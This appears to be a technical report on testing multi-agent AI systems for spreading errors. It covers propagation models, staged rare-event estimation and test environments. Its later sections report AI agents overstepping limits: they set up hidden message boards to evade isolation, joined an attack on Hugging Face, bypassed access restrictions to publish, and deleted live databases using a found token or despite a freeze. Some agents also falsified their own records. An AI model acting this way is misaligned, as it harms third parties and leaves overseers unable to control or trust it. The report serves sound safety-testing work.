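The product runs over every agent j whose output agent i reads. The transmission rate, β, is the chance that an agent with the error passes it to a given reader in one round. The recovery rate, δ, is the chance that an agent with the error drops it. The first term covers agents that already had the error and kept it. The second covers agents that did not have it, and its square bracket is the chance that at least one agent they read passes it on.

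The equation treats each agent's influence as an independent attempt. This assumption is doubtful when several agents repeat one source, or when they share a language model and tend to accept the same mistakes.

While the error is still rare, the equation simplifies to

sᵢ(t + 1) ≈ (1 − δ) sᵢ(t) + β Σⱼ sⱼ(t).

The connections can be written as a matrix A, with a 1 wherever agent i reads agent j and a 0 elsewhere. Its spectral radius, ρ(A), is the largest absolute value of its eigenvalues. If every agent reads the same number of others, the spectral radius equals that number. In the long run, the simplified equation multiplies the error by 1 − δ + βρ(A) each round, so the error grows if

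βρ(A) > δ.

Suppose four agents all read one another, with a transmission rate of 0.37 and a recovery rate of 0.025. Each agent reads three others, so the spectral radius is 3. The transmission rate times the spectral radius is 1.11, far above the recovery rate, so the error grows. If one agent starts with the error, the full equation gives the expected share of agents with it as 52% after one round, 76% after two and 89% after three.

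Better recovery alone could not prevent this growth, because even if every agent dropped the error after one round, each would first have passed it to an average of 1.11 others. With the recovery rate at 0.025, the transmission rate would have to fall below about 0.008 to stop the growth. According to this model, the developer should concentrate on making agents less likely to accept the error, or on removing connections between them.

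Xie and colleagues estimated these two rates from experiments with five agents. They gave one agent a random codeword and counted another as having adopted it once the codeword appeared in its output. They ran 20 trials of five rounds for each topology. The table adds the spectral radius, which follows from how they connected the agents:

| Topology | Spectral radius | Transmission rate | Recovery rate | βρ(A) | Agents with the codeword at the end |
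|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| All agents read one another | 4 | 0.37 | 0.025 | 1.48 | 98% |
| Four agents exchange messages with a hub | 2 | 0.67 | 0.000 | 1.34 | 100% |
| One-way chain | 0 | 0.92 | 0.005 | 0 | 92% |

The full equation matched the average results closely, but this is a fairly easy test, because the researchers fitted two rates for each topology to only four later points on a curve. A codeword also has no meaning for the task, so its spread shows how readily agents copy text. They might be more careful with a wrong refund.

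### Why the criterion fails for a chain

The growth condition gives the wrong answer for the one-way chain. Xie and colleagues call this topology "layered", but their appendix shows that each agent passes its output only to the next. The spectral radius of such a chain is always zero, so the condition predicts no growth whatever the recovery rate. In fact, the codeword reached 92% of the agents.

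The spectral radius describes what happens over many rounds, but a workflow may end long before then. In a one-way chain, an agent that drops the error cannot get it back from agents further along, so the error eventually dies out. But at a recovery rate of 0.005, an agent keeps the error for an average of 200 rounds, while this experiment lasted five. Even if each agent had only one chance to pass the error on, the error would have about a 72% chance (0.92⁴) of reaching the fifth agent.

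The condition provides little information about a short workflow. If the second agent also replied to the first, the spectral radius would rise from 0 to 1 and the condition would predict growth, but the error could reach every agent with or without that reply.

Errors also spread through chains in working software. In another experiment, Xie and colleagues placed an outdated notice about a moved data source in the first agent's instructions. The notice spread to all four agents in MetaGPT and to an average of 89% of the agents in a four-agent chain built with LangChain, a software toolkit for language models. A wrong value from a tool might spread less, because agents may trust their instructions more than an ordinary message, but these rates are still hard to reconcile with a prediction of no growth. Xie and colleagues describe the criterion as a heuristic, not a calibrated predictor of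 risk, and a tester should not use it to skip testing a chain.

For a workflow with a fixed number of steps, the tester can instead add up the effects along every path. Yu and colleagues treat each turn of an agent as a separate point, so three rounds of discussion become one longer path without loops. From pairs of clean and faulty runs, they estimate how much a change in each agent's input alters its output. If the matrix W contains the strength of each direct connection, the combined effect is

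I + W + W² + … + Wᴸ,

where L is the number of steps in the longest path. The first term, I, stands for the effect at the starting point, W for effects one step away, and W² for effects two steps away. The sum always ends, so it needs no growth condition.

Suppose the wrong flight affects the messages agent directly through the database with a strength of 0.4. It also reaches that agent through the coordinating agent, in two steps with strengths of 0.6 and 0.5, which adds 0.6 × 0.5 = 0.3 for a total of 0.7. Making the coordinating agent check the flight would remove at most 0.3 of this, so the airline would do better to start with the database entry.

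Yu and colleagues tested their method on six workflows with three Qwen models. Its predictions had an average rank correlation of 0.84 with the measured spread, compared with 0.47 for a regression that predicted the final effect directly. The high rank correlation means that the method is good at identifying the conditions with the most spread, but the predicted amounts may still be inaccurate. The tester should therefore use the method to choose which faults to run and then measure the spread.

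How far an error spreads also depends on which agent it starts in. Xie and colleagues planted an error in either a central agent or one of its workers, using two common agent frameworks, LangGraph and CrewAI. Errors planted in the central agent spread to the whole system in both frameworks. When the error started in a worker, the infection rate was 9.7% in LangGraph and 15.9% in CrewAI. If the airline planted errors only in the payments agent, it could seriously underestimate the effect of an error in the coordinating agent.

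They also found that late corrections left more rounds affected by the error, an average of 3.9 when the correction came at step 6 and 1.0 at step 2. But this measure includes errors made before the correction, so it would rise even if the agents accepted every correction immediately. To find out whether agents resist a late correction, the tester has to count the errors that remain after it.

### Repair along the way

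Agents can also remove errors as they pass work along. In *Hallucination Cascade*, Jamshidi, Moradi Dakhel and colleagues (2026) had chains of two or three language models write about subjects such as DNA and the Roman Empire. Each model received the original question and all the earlier answers. The researchers scored every answer from 0 to 1 for unsupported claims, and in the three-model chains the average fell from 0.422 to 0.272.

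They also followed individual claims from one model to the next. The next model corrected 35.2% of them, weakened 19.4%, preserved the error in 21.3%, and made it worse in 7.3%. It thus corrected errors much more often than it made them worse, the opposite of what happened with the codeword and the outdated notice.

Part of the improvement came from the choice of models. The average scores of GPT-5.3 and LLaMA-3-70B match those of the first and third positions, so GPT-5.3 apparently always wrote first in these runs and LLaMA-3-70B always wrote third. When the researchers changed the order in a separate comparison, GPT-5.3 scored 0.326 or 0.338 when it wrote last, compared with about 0.42 when it wrote first. More than half of the improvement therefore remains when GPT-5.3 is compared with itself.

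The type of error probably explains much of the contrast with the experiments by Xie and colleagues. A model can check a statement about DNA against what it learned in training, but it has no such knowledge of a passenger's booking. The airline's agents can correct a wrong flight only if one of them reads the reservation, so a tester can learn little about them from a good result on general knowledge.

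Agents can also damage correct information when they repair errors. In the three-model chains, factual accuracy fell slightly, from 0.789 to 0.769. The models deleted 11.4% of the claims they received and spoiled or needlessly removed another 3.8% that had been correct. The tester should check what happens to the correct values as well as the planted error. If the messages agent is unsure about the £84 figure and leaves the refund out of its email, it has stopped the error, but the passenger still does not know that £48 is due.

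## Combining the levels, stopping early and testing the worst case

Once the airline has followed its false flight confirmation through every level, it has four separate rates, but it wants to know how often a false reply from the booking tool ends up as a wrong entry in another company's records.

### From four rates to one

For that to happen, the error normally has to cross four boundaries. The reservations agent must act on the false reply (call level) and leave the error uncorrected when its run ends (agent level). Another agent must then act on it (workflow level), and the result must enter an outside system (installation level). The chance of all four is

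P = p₁ × p₂ × p₃ × p₄.

Each factor after the first is a conditional probability, measured only among the runs that crossed the previous boundary. If all four factors are 0.1, the error crosses every boundary in 1 run out of 10,000.

Engineers estimate rare failures in the same way, using a technique now called multilevel splitting or subset simulation. Physicists introduced it in the 1950s, according to *Fluctuation Analysis of Adaptive Multilevel Splitting* (Cérou and Guyader, 2014). *Subset Simulation Method for Rare Event Estimation* (Zuev, 2015) illustrates it with coins. A long run of heads is very rare, but each further head has a chance of one half, which is easy to measure.

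López (2026), in *Sequential Monte Carlo for Network Resilience Assessment and Control*, applies the method to failures in wireless networks and gives an approximate formula for its precision. With M runs at each level, the relative variance of the estimate is the sum of (1 − pₖ) / (pₖM) over the levels. For four levels of 0.1 and 1,000 runs at each, this is

4 × 0.9 / (0.1 × 1,000) = 0.036.

The square root is 0.19, so the estimate has a relative error of about 19%. If the airline used the same 4,000 runs on complete cases, it would see 0.4 events on average, and about two times in three it would see none. Zuev calculates that a 10% error at this failure rate takes a million direct runs. The staged method would need about 14,400 by López's formula.

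Cérou and Guyader show that the saving is largest when all the levels have the same chance of being crossed. Many applications adjust the levels to make these chances equal, but an agent tester has to use the system's existing boundaries. López also keeps the levels fixed, because they mean something to the operator, and continues each one until enough runs have crossed it, so harder levels get more runs. With 1,000 runs at each level, a level with a chance of 0.01 adds 0.099 to the relative variance, 11 times as much as a level with a chance of 0.1.

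An error can also skip a level. The loyalty programme reads the airline's database directly, so a wrong flight can reach the programme before any other agent has acted. The product still holds if the tester ranks the boundaries and counts a run as reaching a level when it reaches that level or a higher one.

Recent studies have applied staged estimation to language models. *Quantifying Behavioral Tails in Black-Box Language Models* (2026) uses subset simulation, and *Estimating Rare Events in Language Models with Proper Evaluation* (2026) uses a form of multilevel splitting. Both rely on a numerical score that shows how close an output came to the failure. In *Rare Event Estimation via Iterative Unalignment*, Yang, Mittal and colleagues (2026) point out that many agent failures have no such score. For example, a run shows whether an agent deleted important data, but not how close it came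 if it didn't.

Their own method does not use stages. It changes a copy of the model so that the failure becomes common, then corrects the count for that change. They tested it on two small models, with events as rare as one in a billion. An airline that rents a commercial model cannot change its weights, but it can use stages, because a planted fault provides the missing score, which is how far the fault spread. The fault came closer to the loyalty programme in a run that put the wrong flight into the shared database than in one where the agent caught the error.

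If no run crosses one of the boundaries, the product of the four levels is zero, which the data don't justify. The tester should instead use an upper bound for that level, like the 3/n bound for a single test. But four bounds that each hold with 95% confidence do not give 95% confidence in their product, because any one of them may be wrong. Using 98.75% bounds at all four levels solves this. For a level where no run crosses the boundary, that bound is about 4.4/n.

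The product is a rate per planted fault. To estimate how often the failure will happen in service, the airline also needs to know how often its booking tool gives a false confirmation. If it does so once in 1,000 changes, a chance of 1 in 10,000 per fault becomes 1 in 10 million per change.

### Starting each level where the last one ended

The calculation depends on a condition that is easy to break. Every level must start from states that the level below produced.

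In López's procedure, the software saves the complete state of each run when it crosses a boundary. It then draws from the saved states, with repeats, until it again has the full number of runs, and continues each one with fresh randomness. For the airline, a saved state would contain the agents' histories and notes, the database, and the messages already sent. If 100 of 1,000 runs cross the first boundary, about ten runs start from each saved state at the next level.

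Writing a wrong flight into the database by hand and starting the workflow test from there would be quicker, but it could leave out something that affects the result. After a real false confirmation, the coordinating agent's history may also contain the message "The change worked", and a run's chance of reaching the next level can depend on the state in which it enters the current one. Lagnoux and Lezaud (2016) build their analysis on this dependence in *Multilevel branching splitting algorithm for estimating rare event probabilities*.

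Suppose half of the real entry states have no such message and let the error through 10% of the time, like the handwritten record, while the other half have the message and let the error through 90% of the time. The realistic chance at this level is then 0.5 instead of 0.1, which raises the total from 1 in 10,000 to 5 in 10,000. More runs from the handwritten record would not reveal the mistake, because they would only make the estimate of 0.1 more precise.

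The same condition applies if the tester had to plant a more convincing fault to get past the reservations agent. The result helps find weak points, but the tester can't multiply it by rates measured with the original fault.

Copying states also has a drawback, because ten runs from one saved state are likely to end alike. López's formula does not account for this. If the correlation among the runs is 0.3, the low end of what Mustahsan and colleagues found for repeated runs of a task, 1,000 such runs give about as much information as 270 independent ones. The relative error in the example rises from 19% to roughly 33%. Saving more distinct states at the early levels, where runs need few resources, reduces the problem.

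The saved states can also be used to compare safeguards. The airline could continue from the same 100 wrong records twice, once with its current software and once with a rule that the messages agent must read the reservation before writing to the passenger. López interprets a lower chance at an early level as greater robustness and a lower chance at a late level as better recovery or containment.

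### When containment justifies stopping

An error cannot reach the top level more often than it reaches any level on the way. Suppose the airline has shown that a false confirmation leaves the reservations agent in at most 1 run in 1,000. If the airline would accept that rate even if every such error reached a partner's records, it can stop testing this fault. The acceptable rate depends on the harm, so a fault that could cancel a passenger's ticket needs a lower limit than one that misprints a seat number.

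For this argument to work, "contained" has to mean that nothing harmful went on to the next level. An agent that catches an error may still pass something on. In the clean run, the reservations agent reports that the change worked. After catching the false confirmation, it accurately reports that the change failed, but the coordinating agent then has to handle a failure that didn't occur in the clean run, and might book a second flight. The tester can stop safely if the records, messages and notes match those of a clean run, apart from ordinary variation. Otherwise, the accurate failure message is a starting state for the next level.

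Containment can also depend on conditions that change at higher test levels. When tested alone, the payments agent might always check the ticket record before paying, but in the workflow the coordinating agent may already have told it that the fare is settled. *Testing and Evaluation of Agentic AI Systems In Military Command and Control* (2026) similarly notes that an agent that has accumulated context during a mission is no longer the one that testers examined in isolation. It still treats single-component results as informative after integration, so that system tests can concentrate on the interactions.

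Stopping early is easiest to defend when the barrier is a fixed rule in ordinary software. If the payment tool rejects any refund that differs from the ticket record, no message between agents can make it accept one. If the barrier is an agent's habit of checking, the airline should repeat at least part of the test in the full workflow.

### Parts that pass alone and fail together

Early stopping handles faults that start in a low-level component and spread to higher levels. Some failures occur without any faulty low-level component, so testing the components gives no reason to continue to higher levels.

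Suppose the reservations agent may reinstate a cancelled booking, and the payments agent may refund one. Neither agent alone can give a passenger both a seat and a refund. But if the payments agent refunds a cancelled booking and the reservations agent then reinstates it, the passenger has both, even though each request was valid by itself.

*Safety is Non-Compositional* (Spera, 2026) proves that this can happen whenever an outcome needs two capabilities at once. Two agents that each have one of the capabilities are safe alone but unsafe together. The counterexample is deliberately tiny, and Spera acknowledges that security researchers have known about the phenomenon for decades. The paper also finds that 42.6% of 900 recorded multi-tool runs contain steps that need more than one prerequisite. This figure measures how common joint dependencies are, not how often runs are unsafe.

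*Pandora's Toolbox Or Why Agent Safety Cannot Be Verified* (2026) gives another proof, using one agent that never requests a tool and another that halts on every input when it runs alone. Each is safe by itself, but a matching pair in the same system calls a dangerous program. Testing only the second agent would therefore not reveal the danger.

Replacing agents one at a time creates a similar gap. The airline might test a new payments agent with its existing agents, and separately do the same with a new messages agent, without ever testing the two new agents together. *Compatibility and future-proof testing for multi-agent systems* (2026) gives a counterexample in which agents that each pass against a common reference group are unsafe with one another. It proposes a stricter test under which all passing agents would be compatible, but proves that any test of this kind must miss some agents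 that would qualify.

Testing every combination soon becomes impractical because the number of tests grows exponentially with the number of agents. *Compositional Safety Failures in Harness Evolution* (2026) points to combinatorial interaction testing, a software method for finding faults that occur only with particular combinations of settings. A common version covers every pair of options from different settings. Ten settings with two options each have 1,024 combinations, but six well-chosen configurations include every such pair. These tests could still miss a failure that depends on three particular settings.

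Reid and colleagues note that interaction failures often take several rounds to emerge and grow, and they recommend assembling all the agents as they will be deployed. The airline therefore needs some long runs of the complete system even if every planted fault stops at the first call.

### Why the battery field stopped relying on one failing cell

The battery test began with a single failing cell, and such failures are rare. ACP cites a 2012 Sandia National Laboratories estimate that between one in 10 million and one in 40 million cells fail, and says CATL has since reduced its own rate to one in a billion. At a rate of one in 10 million, about one in 24,000 cabinets with 416 cells, like the CATL system's, would contain a failing cell.

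The Electric Power Research Institute, an American non-profit, examined the causes of 81 incidents at commercial and grid batteries (EPRI, 2024). Only 26 had enough public information to classify. The analysts attributed three of these directly to cells or modules. Most of the 26 began in the controls (sensors, software and communications) or in other equipment such as wiring, cooling and enclosures.

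Three may be too low, because the analysts often had to rely on engineering judgement and a fire can destroy the evidence of a manufacturing defect. They also classified some South Korean incidents as control failures because the operators had charged the batteries beyond recommended limits, although weak cells may have contributed. But even if the cells caused a much larger share of the incidents, many would still have started elsewhere.

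A test that heats one cell could miss failures like those in the September 2022 fire at the Elkhorn battery in California. A valve had come loose while a vent shield was being installed incorrectly, and rain entered the enclosure. The water caused electrical arcs, which drove one battery unit into thermal runaway. Alarms had reported a loss of insulation two days earlier, but the control system did not escalate them properly to the operator. EPRI concludes that proper reporting could have prevented the fire from consuming the whole unit.

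Products with good test results burned as well, and ACP calls these fires the main reason for changing the test. Kevin Fok of the battery maker LG Energy Solution described the same mismatch at an industry panel reported in Mobility Engineering Technology's *Experts agree on need for large-scale fire testing*. Fire had not spread in unit tests, yet it consumed the whole enclosure in real incidents. The earlier results may have been correct for one failing cell in an otherwise intact cabinet, but they are a poor guide to what happens in a cabinet with water in it.

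EPRI reports that the failure rate of grid-scale battery systems fell by 97% between 2018 and 2023, but the industry had lost confidence that the staged test covered the fires that still occurred.

### A whole enclosure on fire

UL published the sixth edition of UL 9540A in March 2026. Laboratories still test the cell and the module, but good results no longer end the procedure. Every relevant system then goes through a large-scale fire test, which starts with a fully developed fire in one enclosure.

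The tester may light the fire with a propane burner or another source, and the fire must consume most of the available fuel, including cells and plastics. According to Schraiber and Schwalb, the tester also deliberately ignites the gas from the batteries and assumes that an explosion has already opened the enclosure's vents. Other enclosures are placed at the smallest spacing the manufacturer recommends. The test now has explicit pass-fail criteria, and a system fails if the fire spreads from one unit to another.

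Manufacturers had run similar tests before the new edition. Energy-Storage.news' *Fire safety* (2025) describes one by CLOU Electronics, which set fire to one of four fully charged units under an earlier procedure from the testing organisation CSA Group. By CLOU's account, the unit burned for more than 48 hours at over 1,000 °C. The companies involved reported that the fire stayed in that unit.

Most lithium-ion systems no longer need the unit-level test. UL Solutions' *UL 9540A Test Method for Battery Energy Storage Systems (BESS)* lists two exceptions, home batteries and systems that actively prevent thermal runaway from spreading. The second exception makes sense because a fire that already fills the enclosure provides little evidence of whether such a system could have stopped a small one. The new edition takes effect on 1 January 2027, and UL Solutions offers tests under both editions,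 so a buyer has to ask which edition was used for a given result.

ACP criticises the new test because the standard specifies in detail where to place temperature sensors but leaves nearly all other measurements optional. A site designer may also need to know which toxic gases the fire gives off and how much heat reaches nearby equipment, such as an oil-filled transformer. ACP recommends recording when each safety system came on, how the fire damaged it and whether communications still worked. The test is expensive and destroys the product, so a manufacturer who skips these measurements wastes much of the test's value.

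### Assuming that an agent is wrong throughout

The equivalent test for agents begins with a whole component already failed. The tester might replace the payments agent's language model with a program that requests a plausible but wrong refund in every case. The cause of the failure does not matter, because a bad model update or a corrupted memory could have produced the same behaviour. The test shows what the agent's permissions, the limits on its actions and the people around it still prevent.

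Suppose a storm cancels the flights of 1,000 passengers, each due £48, and the agent requests £84 for every one. Each request is below the £100 threshold for staff approval, so no employee sees them, and the airline overpays £36,000. Planting a single £84 request would have shown that a wrong refund can be paid, but it takes the sustained run to show that the airline has no limit on the total.

If the agent requests £150 each time, the staff receive 1,000 approval requests. The test then measures how many they refuse and whether they still check carefully after the first hundred. In a harsher version, all four agents agree on the wrong amount. The remaining barriers are the payment tool's own checks, the accounting staff and perhaps a passenger honest enough to report the error.

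Permissions limit what a failed agent can pass on to others. *Airlock* (Zhan, Forough and colleagues, 2026) describes software that gives a subagent only those permissions that its parent already has and that the administrator allows for that subagent. A failed coordinating agent therefore cannot create a subagent with wider permissions than its own. It can still send bad data to agents that are permitted to act on it, so the software also records what each agent has read.

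They tested ways of stopping such data in a smart-home service. A planning agent supplied a schedule with one corrupted entry to an assistant, which remembered it and sent wrong commands to a lamp. An unrelated agent controlled two other devices. An alert identified the bad schedule 15 seconds after the assistant had begun work. The table gives averages over five runs:

| Response to the late alert | Wrong lamp commands after the alert | Commands by the unrelated agent |
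|---|---|---|
| None | 13 | 10 |
| Reject the faulty schedule | 13 | 10 |
| Cut the flagged agent's future links | 11 | 10 |
| Stop the faulty agent's team | 0 | 10 |
| Block all device commands | 0 | 0 |
| Quarantine everything the schedule reached | 0 | 10 |

Rejecting the schedule after the late alert was too late, because the assistant had already read it. Rejecting it after an early alert prevented every wrong command. Stopping the team and quarantining did equally well here, and with either response the assistant gave no correct answers after the late alert. The comparison assumes an alert, so it does not show whether anyone would notice the fault. It also excludes agents that adapt to evade the controls.

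A worst-case test should continue after the agents are shut down. Zhan and colleagues summarise an incident of July 2026 in which OpenAI's agents, supposedly isolated from one another during a cybersecurity evaluation, used shared credentials that they legitimately held to turn a software repository into a message board. The monitoring system picked this up, but nobody saw at the time how much it mattered, so the agents kept running. OpenAI later halted the experiments and wiped the repository. Within two days, newly started agents had built another board, and about 700 agents later joined an attack on the company Hugging Face. A tester who recorded only that the agents had stopped would have counted the first shutdown as a success. Restarting the system with the same credentials and tasks would have been a better check.

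Some experiments make only some of a group's agents bad and count how many the group can tolerate. In *Rethinking the Reliability of Multi-agent System* (2025), groups of seven language-model agents in most topologies still reached consensus on school mathematics problems when six members were malicious. Groups of conventional programs tolerated two or three malicious members. On XSTest, a set of safe and unsafe requests, the language-model groups did best only in well-connected topologies. Neither task depends on an outside record such as a passenger's booking, so the airline should not expect the same tolerance from its own agents.

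*Can AI Agents Agree?* (2026) also controlled the share of faulty agents and found that groups mostly failed by making no decision rather than a wrong one. At the airline, such a failure would leave passengers waiting but put no wrong entries in the records. The tester should count stalled cases separately, because a count of wrong entries alone would make a stalled system look safe.

A worst-case start cannot show whether the payments agent would have noticed a wrong fare, because the test has removed the agent's judgement. It also cannot show how often a real fault would get that far. Testers can estimate both by planting a small fault and combining the rates at which faults pass from each level to the next. An airline that relies on one agent to catch another's mistakes still needs this smaller test, as does a battery maker with an active protection system. But the smaller test covers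 only the causes that someone thought to plant, and the fault may never reach the outer limits. The worst-case start reaches them every time and shows how much damage they allow, whatever the cause.

The result of the worst-case test does not belong in the product of the four rates, because the level below did not produce the test's starting state. It could serve as a cautious value for the last factor only if no real state would get past the outer barriers more easily than the tested one. The most extreme error often fails that condition because it goes to staff for approval, so the tester should include a failed agent whose requests all look normal.

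## Testing with connected systems without causing harm

At the installation level, the airline's agents work with the finance system, the loyalty programme, the email service and people. If a tester plants the false flight confirmation while all of these are live, the partner company may award points for the wrong flight, and a real passenger may turn up on the wrong day. The tester can prevent this by replacing some of the connected systems, but may then miss any cascade that runs through a replaced system.

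### Simulated, copied, shadow and live environments

A simulated service is a program that answers the agents' requests in place of the real one. It costs little to run, resets in seconds and can produce any fault on demand. It can reveal cascades among the agents, but it can reveal cascades in outside systems only if its author has modelled them. Suppose the real finance system refuses a whole night's payments when one refund has no matching ticket. If the developers don't know this, their simulated finance system will accept the payments and the test will miss the failure.

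A full copy of the environment would reveal that failure, because it runs the airline's real software on separate machines. Many companies already keep such a copy, called a staging environment, for trying out changes. It can't include the partner's loyalty programme unless the partner provides a copy too, and no passengers answer the emails. It also tends to carry less traffic than the real system, so it may not reveal failures that appear only when a storm brings in 1,000 cases at once. If the copy contains passengers' real addresses and the email service is still connected, the test will email those passengers.

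In a shadow run, the agents receive live requests while the staff or the existing software handle the same requests as usual. The test software records what the agents try to do but carries out none of it. This shows how the agents respond to real passengers and to faults that occur naturally in the data they read. For example, the airline could learn how often its fare tool returns an out-of-date value, but not how often the booking tool falsely confirms a change, because the agents never make a real one.

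A shadow run cannot reveal any cascade that starts with a changed record, because it changes no records. It can also introduce faults. If the reservations agent "moves" a passenger and then rereads the booking, it finds the old flight, just as it would after a false confirmation. The test software can avoid this by storing the agents' changes and including them in later replies, but that part of the environment is then a simulation again.

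In a limited live release, the agents act on the real systems in a small number of cases while staff watch closely. Only this environment shows how partner companies and passengers actually react, but any harm the agents cause is also real. With so few cases, rare failures can stay hidden. Slow failures can too if, for example, nobody checks a wrong points balance until the end of the year.

OpenAI's *Safety and alignment in an era of long-horizon models* (2026) describes a limited release, to the company's own staff, of a model built to work alone for long periods. Staff saw unwanted behaviour that the existing pre-release tests had not captured. OpenAI paused access, turned the failures into new tests and added a monitor that reviews a whole run and can pause it. It then replayed a small set of the environments in which the model had misbehaved. The new safeguards caught considerably more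 of the unwanted actions, and OpenAI judged the ones they missed to be of low severity.

Replaying a past incident is an easy way to test a repair, but a replay in which nothing goes wrong is weak evidence by itself. OpenAI notes that the agent may not try the same action again and that the reconstructed environment is imperfect. A tester should count the replays in which the agent tried the action and report how many of those the safeguard stopped.

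### What chaos engineering offers

Engineers who run large online services sometimes cause small failures in them on purpose, a practice called chaos engineering. Netflix made it widely known in the early 2010s with Chaos Monkey, a program that shut down the company's own servers at random during working hours, when engineers were there to respond. An experiment has four parts:

- The steady-state measure is a number that shows whether the service is doing its job. Netflix used the number of videos that customers started per second.
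- The hypothesis is a prediction about that number, for example that it will stay in its normal range if one server fails.
- The limited scope is the part of the service that the fault may affect, often a small share of customers.
- The abort condition is a value of the measure at which the engineers end the experiment and remove the fault.

The hypothesis needs little change to work for agents. The airline might predict that after one false confirmation, its database will match the actual reservation again within ten minutes, and that no passenger will receive a wrong itinerary in the meantime.

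Activity levels may not reveal a silent fault. The agents could complete as many rebookings per hour as usual while writing the wrong flight into every record. A better measure compares two independent records, such as the refunds the airline paid and the refunds due according to the tickets.

Restricting an agent test to a small share of customers is also a poor way to limit its scope. This works for a website if each request affects only the customer who made it, but an agent that handles a single case may have a login that can change every case. The tester therefore has to limit the agent's permissions and total spending, as well as the number of cases.

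Agents differ most from servers when a test has to be aborted. A failed server can usually go back to work once engineers restart it. But by the time the airline withdraws the false confirmation, the wrong flight may already be in the database, an agent's notes and an email. The tester should stop the agents before correcting any of these. Otherwise an agent might see the passenger back on the old flight, mistake this for a new problem and rebook her again.

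In *Wild AI-related reliability incidents are coming*, Hochstein (2026), a reliability engineer, expects something similar when companies let agents respond to outages. He worries that an agent will try to fix a complex failure and make it worse before any person becomes involved. The staff would then have to understand both the original failure and the agents' repairs, perhaps while the agents are still making more. A tester can try out this prediction in a full copy by planting a fault that the agents cannot repair and counting what they change before they ask for help.

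### Actions that nobody can undo

An abort condition cannot protect against an irreversible action, because the measure that triggers it changes only after the action. The tester has to block such actions in advance. The airline could hold outgoing emails in a queue, send refunds to its own account and reject every deletion.

These blocks prevent whatever would have followed, such as the passenger's reply. To see it, the airline could make real bookings for employees who have agreed to play the passengers. It should not plant a fault in any passenger's case without their agreement, even in a small release.

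Publishing information is particularly hard to reverse. OpenAI describes a test in which its long-running model worked on a public contest to train a small language model in as few steps as possible. The model was told to post its results only to the company's internal chat, but the contest's instructions said to submit them to a public website, and the model got around restrictions on outside access to do so. OpenAI quickly closed the submission, but other participants had already seen it. Six later record entries cite the submission, including one by Anthropic's Claude Opus 4.7, which a different company was evaluating on the same contest.

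In this case the published method was an improvement, so its spread did no obvious harm. But a wrong result could have reached another company's agent by the same route, and closing the original would not have removed it from the later entries.

### Two deleted databases

Jer Crane's company, PocketOS, makes software for car rental businesses. In late April 2026 he gave a coding agent a routine task in the staging environment. According to SecureWorld's *When the Machine Guesses* (2026), the agent found a credential mismatch, looked for a way around it and came across an access token in an unrelated file. Crane published his account, *An AI Agent Just Destroyed Our Production Data. It Confessed in Writing*, under the name lifeof_jer. The agent, Cursor running Claude Opus 4.6, took nine seconds to delete the live database and all its volume-level backups with a single request to Railway, PocketOS's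 infrastructure provider.

Crane then asked the agent to explain. In the reply quoted in TechSpot's *AI coding agent running Claude wiped a startup's database*, the agent said it had guessed that the deletion would affect only staging and had not checked whether the live system used the same storage volume. An agent's account of its own reasons is weak evidence, but a tester can compare its statement about the missing check with the log.

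Computing's *AI coding agent goes rogue, deletes company database in nine seconds* reports a 30-hour outage. Railway's chief executive helped restore lost data, according to *AI Coding Agent Deletes Startup's Entire Production Database in 9 Seconds* (2026).

In the other case, Jason Lemkin, founder of the software business community SaaStr, tried out a coding agent from Replit in July 2025 and posted about the experiment. Based on those posts, Fortune (2025) reports that the agent deleted a live database with information on more than 1,200 executives and over 1,190 companies. It did so during a "code and action freeze", which was supposed to prevent any change to live systems.

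| Level | PocketOS | SaaStr |
|---|---|---|
| Call | A credential failed; later, the provider accepted a request to delete the storage | The live system accepted a destructive change during the freeze |
| Agent | Used a token it had found and guessed what the deletion would affect | Made changes that the freeze ruled out |
| Workflow | No handover to another agent reported | No handover to another agent reported |
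| Installation | Live database and backups deleted, customers without service | Live business records deleted |

An agent-level test could have exposed the behaviour at PocketOS. The tester would give the agent a credential that fails and leave a harmless, traceable token in an unrelated file. If the agent uses the token, it fails the test. Ruling out the behaviour would take many runs, because agents usually react well to a refusal, as they did in Mazumder and Lia's experiments.

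That test would not have shown how much damage the token could do. A simulated provider might not have shown it either, because a developer who believed that staging and live storage were separate would have built the simulation that way. In a full copy in a separate account, with storage and backups arranged the same way, one request would have deleted both. Even without running an agent, an employee could have looked up what the token could delete.

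In the SaaStr case, a call-level test would have been enough to show that the freeze was not enforced. Someone could have switched on the freeze and sent a harmless change to a disposable database. The freeze cannot have blocked changes at the database, because the agent's command succeeded. An agent-level test would have been less conclusive, since an agent that respects the freeze in every test run may still break it later.

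Owners' published accounts can't show how common such losses are. *An AI agent destroyed this coder's entire database* (Nolan, 2026) reports a third case, which happened to the engineer Alexey Grigorev while he was using Claude Code to update a website. The two cases in the table show that a single agent with access to the live system can directly cause a serious failure at the installation level.

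### When the test itself does the damage

Lemkin lost his data while experimenting with a tool. The July 2026 attack on Hugging Face, a platform for sharing AI models, also began with a test, in which OpenAI was evaluating how well its agents could exploit software flaws. The attack harmed Hugging Face even though the company had no part in the test.

The fullest outside account is *Brief independent investigation of agents' behavior, reasoning and collaboration* (2026) by METR, a research organisation that evaluates AI models. Two METR staff and a researcher from Redwood Research spent six days at OpenAI studying the agents' messages and about 1,300 records of individual runs.

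OpenAI had launched tens of thousands of agents, each supposed to work in isolation. Some had received tasks that were impossible because of a flaw in the benchmark. It was mostly these agents that began looking for ways to cheat, and in doing so they found that a shared internal service let them leave messages for one another. About 1,200 agents joined the resulting message board and exchanged more than 70,000 messages and files. Around 700 of them later took part in the attack on Hugging Face. METR concludes that they mainly wanted to understand how the evaluation was scored. They believed that the scoring software would check how they had obtained their answers, but as far as METR could tell, OpenAI had not built such a check.

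The impossible tasks acted as unintended faults. The error spread from the task to the agent that tried to cheat, then to other agents over an unplanned connection, and finally to another company. Testing one agent at a time would probably not have revealed this, because the agents reached milestones together that they could not have reached alone. Checking that the system can complete each task when no fault is planted would have removed one of the causes, and testers need to do this anyway for a fair comparison.

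Some agents also falsified parts of their own records. METR found this in roughly 7% of the transcripts it evaluated, always on a small scale. The tester should therefore keep a second record that the agents cannot change, such as a capture of the network traffic or the outside service's log.

METR's numbers are approximate because its data lacked a small part of the agents' communication. There was also so much data that the investigators relied heavily on AI agents' analysis, which they describe as often unreliable.

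Tests at organisations other than OpenAI also reached outside systems. TechTarget's *When AI agents go rogue* (2026) lists several cases from the same summer. Anthropic disclosed three cases in which Claude models had gained unauthorised access to other organisations' live systems, and one of the three cases went unnoticed for months. Meta said a model had breached another company during a cybersecurity test. In several of the cases, according to TechTarget, the model used an opening that its testers had left by accident, such as an internet connection.

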